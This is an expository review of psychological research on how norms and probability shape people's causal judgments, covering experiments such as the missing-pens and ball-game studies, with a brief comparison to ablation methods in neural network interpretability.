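# Normality in human causal judgment, counterfactual sampling models and resample ablation

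## Choosing one cause among many

Lightning strikes a dead tree and the forest burns down. The fire depended as much on the oxygen in the air as on the lightning, since it would not have happened without both. Yet people say that the lightning caused the fire, and hardly anyone mentions the oxygen. Psychologists and philosophers use the term causal selection for this habit of judging some of the factors an outcome depended on to be more its cause than others.

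When people choose one cause among many, they often pick an unusual factor over an ordinary one. According to the best-known explanations of this pattern, people imagine other ways events could have gone. Researchers who study artificial neural networks do something that looks similar. To find out which part of a network produced an answer, they replace that part's output and check whether the answer changes. In one version, resample ablation, the replacement is the same part's output on another input. How similar the two procedures are depends on their details.

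### Contributing to an outcome and being its cause

Someone asking what caused a forest fire may want a list of everything that contributed to it. The list would include the lightning, the oxygen and the dry weather, but not the colour of the trees or the fact that it was a Tuesday. The same person may also want to know which item on the list was *the* cause. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, distinguish these questions and point out that a complete answer to the first does not answer the second. A perfectly rational observer could know how fires work and everything that happened in the forest that day, and still have no view on whether the lightning was "more of a cause" than the oxygen.

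Causal selection differs from finding out how the world works. A doctor who wonders whether a drug cures headaches does not yet know the causal facts. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) call that problem causal inference, and they reserve the term causal selection for cases where people already know the facts and still rank the causes.

In 1843, John Stuart Mill raised the question of how people choose one cause among many. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré later asked how ordinary thought separates the cause of a house fire, such as an arsonist's act, from a "mere condition" such as oxygen, and *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) examines their account. For a long time, most philosophers thought that how people select causes was hardly worth a theory. David Lewis, whose theory of causation treats every contributing factor alike, wrote in 1973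 that he had nothing to say about such "principles of invidious discrimination". Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, thinks Lewis was at least exaggerating if he meant that people select causes at random, because experiments have since found regular patterns. He agrees with Lewis that some causal judgments involve no selection. In his example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Only Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, and it seems to make no difference how often Billy throws rocks. Woodward cites experiments with simulated collisions, unpublished when he wrote, in which people gave the first object the highest possible rating and the second one zero, however often each kind of event occurred.

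Woodward also has a reservation about the oxygen example. In a 1991 experiment, Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick found that people do not judge a factor to be a cause at all when it is always present. If so, the standard example may mix the two questions, since people who pass over the oxygen might be denying that it was a cause. He prefers to compare the lightning with dry leaves, which are common but not always present. He expects most people would agree that the leaves also caused the fire but rate them lower than the lightning, though he knows of no published experiment that has tested this.

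Psychologists usually measure causal selection with ratings of this sort. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 9, with a statement of the form "this event caused that outcome". They avoided the phrase "how much of a cause" because it is odd English and would hint that the researchers expected an answer in degrees. Philosophers still dispute whether causation itself comes in degrees, but the measure only requires that people's agreement with causal statements does.

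### Causal models and interventions

To say precisely what it means for a factor to contribute, researchers write the situation down as a causal model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, explain the idea with another forest fire, one that lightning or an arsonist's match might start. Each event is a variable, with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the fire is a variable too. An equation connects them. If either flame is enough to start the fire, then

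fire = max(lightning, match),

so the fire takes the value 1 as soon as one of the others does. If the wood is so wet that it needs both flames to get going, the maximum becomes a minimum.

The equals sign here works in one direction only, like an assignment in a programming language. The values of the lightning and the match determine the value of the fire, but starting a fire some other way does not make lightning strike or make the arsonist drop a match.

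Quillien and Lucas use the term "exogenous" for variables that get their values from outside the model. Each exogenous variable has a prior probability, which is the chance one would give the event before knowing whether it happened. Each run of the model draws a value for every exogenous variable according to its prior probability, then calculates the remaining values from the equations. Repeating this many times shows what usually happens.

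In Halpern and Hitchcock's definition, an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. An intervention need not be made by a person; anything that overrides the variable's usual causes counts. Setting a value differs from observing it. A flash of lightning is a very good sign that thunder is coming, but the flash does not cause the thunder, because an electrical discharge causes both (the example is Hart and Honoré's, as Lipton reports it). Hiding the flash from view would not stop the thunder. Researchers write do(X = 0) when X has been set to 0, and X = 0 when it has only been observed to be 0.

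The obvious way to test whether a factor contributed to an outcome is to intervene by setting the factor to 0, keep the other circumstances as they were, and see whether the outcome goes away. This works well in the wet forest, where removing either flame prevents the fire. In the dry forest, if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, the forest still burns when only one of them is removed. By this test neither caused the fire, which cannot be right. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore treat passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for being a cause, and the fuller definition they rely on also allows changes to the other circumstances. The match counts as a cause because it would have made the difference had there been no lightning.

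Halpern and Hitchcock note that people can judge causes differently in two situations whose causal models have exactly the same form. The variables and equations can't explain that difference, so they propose adding a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are.

### Two structures and two kinds of norm

Most experiments on causal selection use the smallest model in which there is anything to select. It has two factors and one outcome. Call the factor that people are judging C, the other factor A and the outcome E. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe the two forms this model usually takes:

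- In a conjunctive structure, E = min(C, A), so the outcome occurs only if both factors occur.
- In a disjunctive structure, E = max(C, A), so the outcome occurs if at least one of the factors occurs.

Lightning and dry leaves form a conjunctive structure, as does a motion detector that goes off only when two people are in the room. An ordinary motion detector forms a disjunctive structure, because one person is enough to set it off.

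C and A are interchangeable in both equations. So if people who know the equation still rate C above A, the equation cannot be their reason. The remaining explanation in these experiments is how normal each factor was.

In Icard and colleagues' account, normality depends on both statistical and prescriptive norms. Statistical norms concern what usually happens, while prescriptive norms concern what ought to happen by moral, legal or other rules. Winters in Oregon are usually overcast, so a sunny one would violate a statistical norm but not a prescriptive one. Someone may believe that the police ought to respect certain rights of criminal defendants but generally don't. For that person, a police officer who ignores those rights is behaving in a statistically normal way but violating a prescriptive norm.

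Some psychologists treat statistical and evaluative norms as two separate influences on causal judgment. Icard and colleagues instead use a single notion of normality, on which an event is abnormal to the extent that it violates either kind of norm. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) had already based its theory on a notion of norm with both a statistical and an evaluative side. The reason for merging them is that they seem to affect causal judgments in the same way. Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine them, for instance when something is common but forbidden.

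Normality also depends on the setting. Oxygen is normal in a house fire, but Hart and Honoré imagined a fire in a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen. Lipton notes that the presence of oxygen would explain that fire. Abnormal factors need not be bizarre. Woodward points out that those in these studies happen reasonably often, just less often than the others.

### The ball game

Morris and colleagues devised a casino game that illustrates these ideas and is simple enough to work through by hand. A player draws a ball from each of two boxes without looking. In the variant that Quillien and Lucas use, the first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, the second holds four blue balls and six black ones, and the player wins only by drawing both green and blue. Morris and colleagues also ran a version in which either colour is enough to win, and the same two boxes can be used to illustrate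 it. In both versions, the player drew a green ball and a blue ball, and won. Did he win because he drew the green ball?

When the question is about the green ball, C = 1 means that he drew green, A = 1 that he drew blue, and E = 1 that he won. The probability that C = 1 is p = 0.1, and the probability that A = 1 is a = 0.4. (For the blue ball, p and a swap values.) The draws are independent, so the probability of each combination of C and A is the product of their separate probabilities.

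| First box | Second box | Chance | Result if both colours are needed | Result if either colour is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | blue | 0.04 | win | win |
| green | black | 0.06 | lose | win |
| black | blue | 0.36 | lose | win |
| black | black | 0.54 | lose | lose |

A player therefore wins 4% of the time when he needs both colours and 46% of the time when either will do. The row that describes this player is the least likely of the four.

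Suppose a friend intervenes in the game by slipping a green ball into the player's hand and leaving the second box to chance. If both colours are needed, his probability of winning is now 0.4, whereas with a black ball it would have been 0. If either colour is enough, it is 1 instead of 0.4. Observing him draw green gives the same probabilities, because nothing in the game affects both the first draw and the result. However, observing a win and forcing one give different probabilities for the first draw. When both colours are needed, a player who won must have drawn green. But if the croupier pays out whatever the balls, which amounts to do(E = 1), the payment is no evidence about the balls and the chance that he drew green is still 0.1.

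If this player had drawn a black ball instead of his green one and kept the blue one, he would have lost in the first version. In the second version he would have won anyway, just as the dry forest burned anyway.

No one is forbidden to draw a green ball, so the game has no prescriptive norms and normality depends only on p and a. This makes the game a clean test of theories about probability, but it can't show how rules and morals affect causal judgment.

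### Interventions on a neural network

A neural network is a series of calculations that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Researchers divide it into components, including single neurons and larger units called attention heads, which carry information from one word of the input to another. A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activation with some other value and running the rest of the network from there. This is an intervention in the sense defined above, because the component is a variable whose value is its activation, and the researcher sets that value to see whether the output depends on it.

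But the calculation needs some value in place of the component's activation, so the researcher has to choose one. In the ball game the choice is easy, because a ball from the first box that isn't green is black. An activation can take an enormous range of values, and "without this component" does not specify any of them. Zero is one option, but if a component's output is close to 5 on every input, the later parts of the network have never received a zero from it, and the network's output may go wrong for that reason alone. The researcher could also use the component's average activation or its activation on a different input. Each replacement compares what the component did with a different alternative, so the same component can look important under one and unimportant under another.

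## How normality changes causal ratings

### The missing pens

In the best-known experiment on norms and causal judgment, Knobe and Fraser (2008) asked people to imagine a philosophy department where the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, even though the receptionist keeps emailing reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, and there are no pens left.

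The story has a conjunctive structure, because the receptionist would still have had a pen if either person had left one. Assistants and professors both usually take pens, so only the rule, and not a statistical norm, distinguishes the two people. Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had.

Still, professors differ from assistants in more than whether they may take pens, and people might simply expect more of a professor. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) addressed this by changing the story so that professors may take pens too, and the receptionist's emails remind everyone of that. Both groups still usually take pens. Participants were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem than with the original story.

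Icard and colleagues use the term abnormal inflation for the effect that this rewriting isolates. In a conjunctive structure, people rate a factor as more causal in a version of the story where it is abnormal than in one where it is normal, while the other factor stays the same. For example, in the ball game where the player needs both colours, the rating of the green ball should go up when the first box holds fewer green balls.

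People probably don't rate a forbidden act as more causal because they assume it is rare, since the pen story says that professors usually take pens. Roxborough and Cumby (2009) set the rule against the habit more directly. In their version, the assistants may take pens but never do, while the professors may not take them but always do. Participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. If normality is a single quantity made up of both kinds of norm, the rule seems to have counted for more than the habit here. One story can't show how much more, or whether a trivial rule would also outweigh a strong habit.

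Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) asked participants about contested subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, and found that people with opposing moral views of an act also gave opposing judgments about what the person who did it had caused. The norm that matters therefore seems to be the one the participant accepts. This evidence is weaker than that from the pen studies in one respect, because researchers cannot randomly assign moral views, and people who disagree about euthanasia probably disagree about other things too.

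### When the other factor is abnormal

In the 1870 case of *Carter v. Towne*, a court had to decide whether a man who sold gunpowder to a child had caused the child's injuries. The child's mother and aunt had hidden the gunpowder where they knew the child could get at it, and the child did. The court held that the seller was not the cause, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Their negligence changed how the court saw the seller's part in the outcome, even though the sale itself was the same.

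In *Causal superseding* (2015), Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues tested whether ordinary people reason as the court did. They were looking for supersession, in which people rate one factor in a conjunctive structure as less causal when the other factor is abnormal than when it is normal. Each of their stories has one factor that never changes and another that is normal in some versions and abnormal in others. The rating of interest is how strongly people agree that the unchanging factor caused the outcome, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

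In the first experiment, with 60 participants, Sue and Bill end up with a matching pair of bookends. Sue always buys the left one from an antique shop, while Bill either buys the right one from a friend or steals it. Bill's causal rating was 4.80 when he bought his bookend and 5.97 when he stole it, another case of abnormal inflation. Sue's rating fell from 4.40 to 3.37 when Bill stole his, although her action was the same.

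Kominsky and colleagues had meant the outcome to be neutral, but participants thought it worse for the pair to own the bookends when Bill had stolen one than when he had paid (2.93 against 5.70 on a scale from very bad to very good). Sue's lower causal rating might therefore have had something to do with the outcome seeming bad. A second experiment, with 120 participants, varied the outcome separately from whether someone broke a rule. Billy and Suzy log on to a central computer at the same moment, and this deletes some emails. The emails contain either dangerous viruses or important customer information, and the company either permits or forbids Billy to log on at that hour. Suzy's causal rating fell from 4.12 to 2.13 when Billy broke the rule. Even among participants who read that the emails contained viruses, and who regarded the outcome as good, her rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90.

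Reuter and colleagues (2014), whose stories Kominsky and colleagues adapted for the computer experiment, asked people to choose which of two agents was the cause. People tended to choose the one who broke a norm, which could be either because they judged that agent more of a cause or because they judged the other less of one. The separate ratings of each agent show that both happen.

The two remaining experiments introduced disjunctive structures, in which either cause alone is enough for the outcome. In one, Suzy is supposed to arrive at the office at nine, and Billy is either supposed to arrive then too or has been told not to. They come in together and set off a motion detector. For some participants the detector needs two people to go off, and for others one is enough. The other experiment varied probability instead of moral rules. In a board game, Alex flips a fair coin and rolls two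 dice, getting heads and a twelve. He needed a dice total above 2 in one version (a 35 in 36 chance) and above 11 in the other (a 1 in 36 chance). For some participants he wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total is high enough, while for others either is enough. Participants rated the statement that Alex won because of the coin flip.

| Story | Structure | Factor rated | Other factor normal | Other factor abnormal |
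|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookends | conjunctive | Sue | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Shared computer | conjunctive | Suzy | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Motion detector | conjunctive | Suzy | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Motion detector | disjunctive | Suzy | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin and dice | conjunctive | coin | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin and dice | disjunctive | coin | 4.27 | 4.46 |

The coin result is the most striking because the coin and dice are the same in each version, and Alex always throws a twelve. The versions differ only in how surprising it is that he got the roll he needed, yet this lowers the coin's causal rating by more than two points. Dice can't do anything wrong, so the effect doesn't depend on anyone breaking a moral rule.

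The effect disappeared in the disjunctive versions. Together, the two findings are evidence against the idea that supersession occurs because factors share a fixed amount of causation, so that one must lose whatever the other gains. If that were right, Billy's misbehaviour should have affected Suzy's rating whether the detector needed one person or two. Kominsky and colleagues instead propose that Suzy's arrival sets off the two-person detector only if Billy is there too, and people can easily imagine him being absent. With the one-person detector, she sets it off whether or not he comes.

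The evidence for "no supersession with disjunction", in the last column of the disjunctive rows, is limited by the precision of the experiments, though. The reported tests imply a margin of error of about 0.6 of a point either way for the motion detector and about a full point either way for the coin. The experiments rule out an effect as large as the one in conjunctive structures, but they would easily miss a small one.

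### Abnormal deflation

Kominsky and colleagues had asked only about Suzy in the motion-detector story, but Icard and colleagues wanted to know about Billy. Their necessity-sufficiency model, designed to fit the effects described so far, also implied that breaking a norm should make a person less of a cause when either factor is enough to produce the outcome. As far as they knew, nobody had considered this effect, which they called abnormal deflation: in a disjunctive structure, people rate a factor as less causal when it is abnormal than when it is normal.

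The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States for the first experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They used four stories about two people, Billy and Suzy. Each story had four versions, which varied whether Billy broke a rule and whether the outcome needed both people or only one. Suzy always followed the rules. One story was the motion detector. In the rule-breaking versions of the others, Billy ignores a signal and a bridge collapses, breaks company policy and information disappears from a network, or steals from a friend and a car starts. Each participant read one version of one story and rated the statement that Billy caused the outcome from 1 to 7. Because they saw only one version, participants couldn't work out which detail the researchers had changed and adjust their answers to it.

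Participants then answered two questions to check that they understood the rule and the structure. Icard and colleagues excluded 54 people who got one wrong, leaving 426.

The second experiment used the same design with four new stories involving statistical norms. It had 480 new participants, of whom 370 remained after the understanding checks. In one story, Professor Smith applies to two university committees for new computers. Depending on the version, the budget committee almost always or almost never approves such applications, and she needs approval from both committees or from only one. Both approve and she gets the computers, and participants say how far they agree that the budget committee's approval caused this.

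| Kind of norm | Structure | Mean rating when the factor violates the norm | Mean rating when it conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 |

In both experiments, violating the norm raised the causal rating in conjunctive stories, where the outcome needed both factors, and lowered it in disjunctive stories, where either was enough. All four differences are statistically significant. Breaking a rule raised the rating by 2.24 points in the conjunctive stories and lowered it by 0.93 in the disjunctive ones. Violating a statistical norm raised it by 1.00 and lowered it by 0.78. Abnormal deflation was therefore weaker than abnormal inflation, at least where people broke rules.

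The size of abnormal inflation also varied between stories in the first experiment. It was smallest in the story where Billy steals from his friend and the car starts, the only one of the four with a good outcome. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good, which would be a separate influence from the one they were testing. The shared-computer experiment gives this little support, since Billy's rating there rose when he broke the rule, with no reliable difference between good and bad outcomes. Abnormal deflation didn't differ significantly between stories in either experiment.

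A weakness of the second experiment is that it excluded 110 people, nearly a quarter of those recruited, for failing a check. The degrees of freedom in the reported tests imply that 204 people remained in the conjunctive versions and only 166 in the disjunctive ones. If the researchers started with about 240 in each, roughly 15% failed in the conjunctive versions and 31% in the disjunctive ones. This needn't produce a false effect, since the relevant comparison is between a normal and an abnormal factor within the same structure. But it suggests that many people find it harder to keep in mind that either factor is enough when both occurred, and the deflation figure describes only those who passed the check.

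Abnormal deflation has drawn so much attention because it is hard to explain in terms of blame. If blame drove the ratings, people who blame Billy for breaking a rule would rate him as more of a cause in every causal structure.

### Changing the probabilities step by step

All these experiments compare two levels of normality, such as "almost never" and "almost always", which can show the direction of an effect but not its shape. To find the shape, Morris and colleagues used the casino game. They gave the chance of a green ball and the chance of a blue ball ten values each, from 10% to 100%, which makes a hundred combinations of p and a. In each combination the player, Joe, draws both colours and wins, and participants rate the green ball as a cause of his win.

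In the version where Joe needs both colours, 999 people each rated up to five randomly chosen combinations, giving about 50 ratings per combination. Another 1,013 people did the same for the version where either colour wins. Because participants could rate several combinations, they might notice that the researchers were changing the proportions and conclude that the proportions ought to matter, a problem Icard and colleagues' design avoided. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's first rating, the main effects were still there.

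When Joe needed both colours, the results agreed with the earlier studies. Green got higher ratings when it was rarer (abnormal inflation) and lower ratings when blue was rarer (supersession). Changes in green's own probability affected its ratings less between about 30% and 80% than near the ends of the range.

Ratings changed far more when the probability of a draw rose from 90% to 100% than over any other step of the same size. Morris and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, fitted a straight line to the cases where the draw in question was uncertain, and extended it to a probability of 100%. If every ball in the first box was green, the line predicted a rating of 0.41 to 0.44 for the green ball, but people's average was 0.27. If every ball in the second box was blue, the line predicted 0.53 to 0.55 for the green ball, but people's average was 0.70.

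When blue was certain, green's rating was also the same whether green was rare or common, unless green was certain too. This makes some intuitive sense, since a player who is certain to draw blue wins or loses on the first box alone. When green was certain, blue's probability made no difference.

Cheng and Novick's view that people don't treat an ever-present factor as a cause at all could explain part of this, but Morris and colleagues point out that it doesn't fit well. People still gave the certain green ball a rating of 0.27, and they rated it highly in the version where either colour wins. The certainty effect from research on decisions could explain the sudden jumps, since people treat the step from almost certain to certain as bigger than other steps of equal size. But it doesn't explain why the probability of one ball stops mattering once the other is certain.

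### A small reverse effect in disjunctive structures

When either colour was enough to win, green's causal rating rose in a fairly straight line as green became more common, with no jump when green became certain. This is abnormal deflation, found this time by varying a probability gradually.

The probability of blue also mattered, which the earlier studies had given no reason to expect. Green was rated higher when blue was unlikely than when blue was likely. Morris and colleagues call this reverse supersession because it is the opposite of supersession in conjunctive structures, where an unlikely blue ball lowers the rating of green. The direction makes some sense, because people favour the common factor over the rare one when either is enough. If one factor lowers the other's rating, it should therefore do so when it is common.

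This effect is small, so it only slightly weakens the claim that there is no supersession with disjunction. Going by the slopes that Morris and colleagues report, the probability of blue mattered about a sixth as much here as when Joe needed both colours, and about half as much as the probability of green. Most of the effect comes from the cases where blue was certain. Without those cases, it is still statistically significant, but Morris and colleagues call it tiny and advise caution about it.

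They see several ways to reconcile it with the earlier null results. The effect may have been too weak to detect in studies that compared only two levels of probability, or it may depend on something about the ball game that other stories lack. The margins of error in the motion-detector and coin studies fit the idea that those studies were too small, and so, weakly, do the ratings. The coin's rating was slightly higher when the dice roll was unlikely (4.46 against 4.27), as reverse supersession predicts, and Suzy's was slightly lower when Billy broke the rule (4.53 against 4.62), but neither difference is distinguishable from chance. For games of chance, the one large study should probably carry more weight than the two small ones. The ball game can't show whether Suzy's rating also rises slightly when Billy breaks a rule.

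So the earlier claim holds only in a weaker form. The normality of the other factor affects causal ratings much less in a disjunctive structure than in a conjunctive one, and in the opposite direction. A theory that predicts no effect in disjunctive structures is therefore slightly wrong about the ball game. Theories of causal judgment now have to match the ratings at this level of detail, and Quillien (2020) used the same ratings to compare several formulas.

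In this version of the game, Joe is certain to win if every ball in the second box is blue, whatever he draws from the first. People still rated the green ball as a cause of the win, giving it 0.64 on average, only a little below the 0.67 to 0.70 that a straight line implied.

### What an average rating hides

When the average rating was near the middle of the scale, participants tended to be split between high and low ratings, rather than agreeing that the green ball was somewhat of a cause. In the version of the game where Joe needs both colours, about 70% of the averages lay between 4 and 6 on the original scale from 1 to 9, but only about 20% of the individual ratings did. Random answers would have fallen in that range a third of the time, because it covers three of the nine points.

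When a rare green ball gets a higher average rating than a common one, each participant may have moved up a little, or a few more may have switched from disagreeing to agreeing. The mean can be the same in both cases, and this applies to every mean reported above. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reviews a large body of psychological research and concludes that people do think about causation in degrees. The averages reported above are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it by themselves. They do establish that normality affects how ready people are to call something the cause, and the four effects require only that.

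### Rules, habits and people

Abnormal inflation has appeared in the bookend and computer studies, both of Icard and colleagues' experiments, and the casino game. That is a good record, but these studies are less independent than their number suggests. Kominsky and Knobe worked on both the 2015 and 2017 papers, Phillips and Tobias Gerstenberg worked on both the 2015 and 2019 papers, and all the participants came from Mechanical Turk.

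The most serious disagreement is about statistical norms, particularly how they affect causal ratings when the unusual event is a person's action. The evidence for a statistical effect in these experiments comes largely from objects such as dice and coloured balls. The budget committee makes decisions, as a person does, but it is still an institution with an approval rate.

*Two Types of Typicality* (2012) returns to the pen story and argues that the term "statistical norm" conflates two things when applied to people. A population-level norm is what members of a group usually do, and an agent-level norm is what a particular person usually does. A professor who has never taken a pen before might work in a department where most professors take them. Readers of the pen story learn what professors typically do, but not whether Professor Smith typically takes pens. The paper also defends the view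 that calling someone the cause of an outcome is close to calling them responsible for it. On that view, information about either kind of statistical norm need not affect causal ratings the way a rule does.

Sytsma (2022), in *Causation, Responsibility, and Typicality*, defends the same view. He accepts ample evidence that breaking rules changes causal ratings. But his account led him to expect a very different pattern for people who depart from a statistical norm, and he reports that the results bear this out. If he is right, rules and habits don't combine into a single quantity for human action, whatever is true of dice. This would also change how to interpret Roxborough and Cumby's study, in which participants judged the professor who broke the rule to be the cause even though professors always took pens. The rule may not have outweighed the habit, because the habit may never have lowered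 the professor's causal rating.

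## Whether the effect comes from blame or from causal thinking

If Sytsma is right that calling someone the cause is close to calling them responsible, we may learn little from the missing pens about how people reason about causes. Professor Smith might get a high causal rating simply because participants disapprove of what he did. Several researchers have proposed this kind of explanation. Their opponents think that people judge causes by imagining alternatives to what happened, and that norms affect which alternatives they imagine. I will call this the counterfactual explanation.

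### Bias, responsibility and conversation

The psychologist Mark Alicke has argued since 1992 that the effect is a bias. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes the mechanism as moral judgment in reverse. Normally, people would work out what someone did and intended before deciding whether to blame them. But when someone breaks a rule, people can want to blame them immediately, and then exaggerate what that person caused to justify the blame. On this view, "cause" is a purely descriptive word that people misapply.

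In Alicke's 1992 experiment, a driver speeds home and collides with another car. He is hurrying to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. Participants seemed to see the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause, although what he was hiding had nothing to do with the crash. But when Sytsma repeated the study, participants also thought the two drivers differed in driving ability, which is relevant to a crash. The original result therefore doesn't show that dislike alone raises causal ratings.

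Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose think people who give rule-breakers higher ratings are using the word correctly, because the everyday notion of a cause is partly normative. If so, causal ratings should depend only on things that properly bear on responsibility, such as what someone knew, and not on their gender or general character. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann have the related view that "cause" is ambiguous. People sometimes interpret the question descriptively and sometimes as a question about whom to hold accountable.

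Another explanation appeals to conversational pragmatics, which concerns what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning. Icard and colleagues cite the philosopher Julia Driver for it. The general idea is that someone who asks what caused a problem usually wants to know what went wrong. "The assistant caused it" could then be true but misleading, because it suggests that the assistant did something out of the ordinary.

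### Lauren and Jane

The best support for the responsibility view comes from a series of experiments by Livengood, Sytsma and Rose in *Following the FAD*. Participants read about a company whose computer system crashes if two people log in at once. Lauren is allowed to log in and Jane isn't, but both do, and the system crashes. On a scale from 1 to 7, 72 participants gave Jane an average causal rating of 5.21 and Lauren 2.42. Another 71 read the story without the log-in rules and gave each woman an average of 2.70.

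When there was no rule to break, people tended to deny that either woman caused the crash. Livengood and colleagues use this to argue against the bias view, which holds that people really think both women caused it and that a wish to blame Jane distorts their answers. If that were right, people should have said that both women caused the crash when there was no rule. The rule seems instead to have raised Jane's rating from a low starting point.

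Lauren's rating was almost the same whether or not Jane broke a rule. This fits poorly with supersession, since Suzy's rating fell by two points in Kominsky and colleagues' similar computer story. But Lauren's rating was already so low without the rule-breaking that it had little room to fall.

In a later version, Lauren is the only person in the story and the system crashes if anyone logs in. Participants still tended to deny that she caused the crash, with average ratings between 2.36 and 2.96. Ratings did not clearly depend on whether she usually logged in, or on whether people in her position usually did. After a second page added the rule about logging in, the averages rose to between 5.56 and 6.02.

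This is hard to reconcile with the counterfactual explanation. If Lauren's log-in is the only factor, there are no others to select it from, so neither rules nor habits should matter much. If the fragile computer counts as a second factor, the story has a conjunctive structure, and an unusual log-in should have raised her rating as a forbidden one did. The size of the rise for the forbidden log-in is less informative, though, because the same people answered twice and could see that only the rule had changed.

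### Causes that nobody can blame

An explanation based on blame has to account for dice and coloured balls, which also get higher causal ratings when the roll or draw is unlikely. Similarly, Kominsky and Phillips (2019) found that people tended to pick the factor that violated a norm as the cause, whether it was a person acting immorally or an object malfunctioning.

One reply to the coin and dice study concerns its wording. Kominsky and colleagues asked whether Alex won "because of" the coin flip, and Livengood and colleagues doubt that this means the same as the coin flip causing him to win. When they tested both wordings on the story with Lauren alone, "The system crashed because Lauren logged in" got an average rating of 4.03, while "Lauren caused the system to crash" got 2.70. This difference is larger than many of the norm effects.

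This is a good reason not to compare ratings across differently worded studies. But it doesn't explain why agreement with the same "because" statement fell by more than two points when Alex needed an unlikely roll, and it doesn't apply to the budget committee or the casino game, where the statements used "caused".

Another reply is that people hold objects responsible too. Livengood and colleagues tentatively expect this, citing evidence that people tend to see all of nature in terms of agents, but they say it needs testing. The reply would also have to cover a green ball that a player happened to draw. That seems implausible, especially as the ball's rating depends on how many other green balls were in the box.

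Conversational pragmatics explains these cases better, because an unlikely event is often more informative to mention than a likely one, whether or not anyone is to blame.

### When breaking a rule lowers the rating

Abnormal deflation is harder for all three rival accounts to explain. A blame theorist could say Billy deserves less blame when Suzy would have set off the motion detector without him. That would explain why his rating doesn't rise, but not why it falls below his rating when he was allowed to be there. The pragmatic account has a similar problem, because an unusual arrival should still be more informative to mention.

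For rule-breaking, though, deflation now looks less secure than it did in 2017. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, retested 29 published effects of norms on various judgments with nearly 2,800 participants. Nine of the effects concerned causation, including those in disjunctive versions of the motion detector, bridge, computer and car battery stories. Among these four, participants again gave the rule-breaker a significantly lower rating only in the battery story.

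The remaining story appears to be the one in which Billy steals from a friend and the car starts. If so, it is a poor test of whether the effect comes from blame, because reluctance to credit a thief with something good could lower Billy's rating whatever alternatives people imagined.

This study found abnormal inflation in the pen story and three of the four conjunctive stories, but not in the conjunctive version of the battery story. Blame theorists can also use this result. Icard and colleagues note that Alicke and colleagues had already found weaker inflation with good outcomes in 2011, although the shared-computer experiment is evidence to the contrary.

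Kirfel and Phillips had to rewrite many of the stories, and they say their study was probably too small to detect some of the weaker effects. By my estimate, about 95 people read each version, so failing to find an effect in one story is weak evidence that there is none. The evidence for deflation with statistical norms doesn't depend on these results, because deflation appeared in the casino game, which had a thousand participants and no wrongdoer.

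### Judging an outcome before it happens

If people adjust their causal judgments to justify blaming someone for an outcome, the effect should be weaker or absent before the outcome has happened. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, tested this with videos in which two balls collide and one of them heads through a forked tube towards a goal, while a paddle either moves or stays still. Before each video, participants read either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it then did. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal. Participants then chose whether the collision, the paddle, the shape of the tube or something else "will cause" the ball to get there.

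In the first experiment, 275 people watched three videos under both rules. They chose a factor more often when it broke the rule: the odds of choosing it were about 14 times as high in one video, 9 times in another and just under 3 times in the third. In a second experiment, with 359 people and four videos, the odds were between 6 and 14 times as high. In a third, with 365 people, the researchers changed the order of events and found that participants also favoured whatever had happened most recently, but the rule still had an effect.

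Each person in these experiments gave six or eight answers, but Henne and colleagues dropped the method they had planned and so analyzed the answers as if they came from different people. The reported margins of error are therefore probably too small, though the effects are large enough that this is unlikely to change the main result.

I don't think the timing alone does much damage to the bias view. Alicke and colleagues describe people as reacting to "good or bad actions or outcomes", and the action has already happened here. Asking what "will cause the ball to reach the goal" also presupposes that the ball will get there. Henne and colleagues accept that one could extend the bias view to cover anticipated blame. It matters more that the videos contain nobody to blame and that a ball entering a goal isn't bad.

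The fourth experiment replaced the rules with habits. Its 211 participants each watched five videos first. In one group's videos the balls never collided, and in the other's they always collided and the paddle always moved to block the tube. Everyone then saw the same test video, in which the balls collide and the paddle doesn't move. Participants more often chose whichever of these two was unusual given the videos they had watched.

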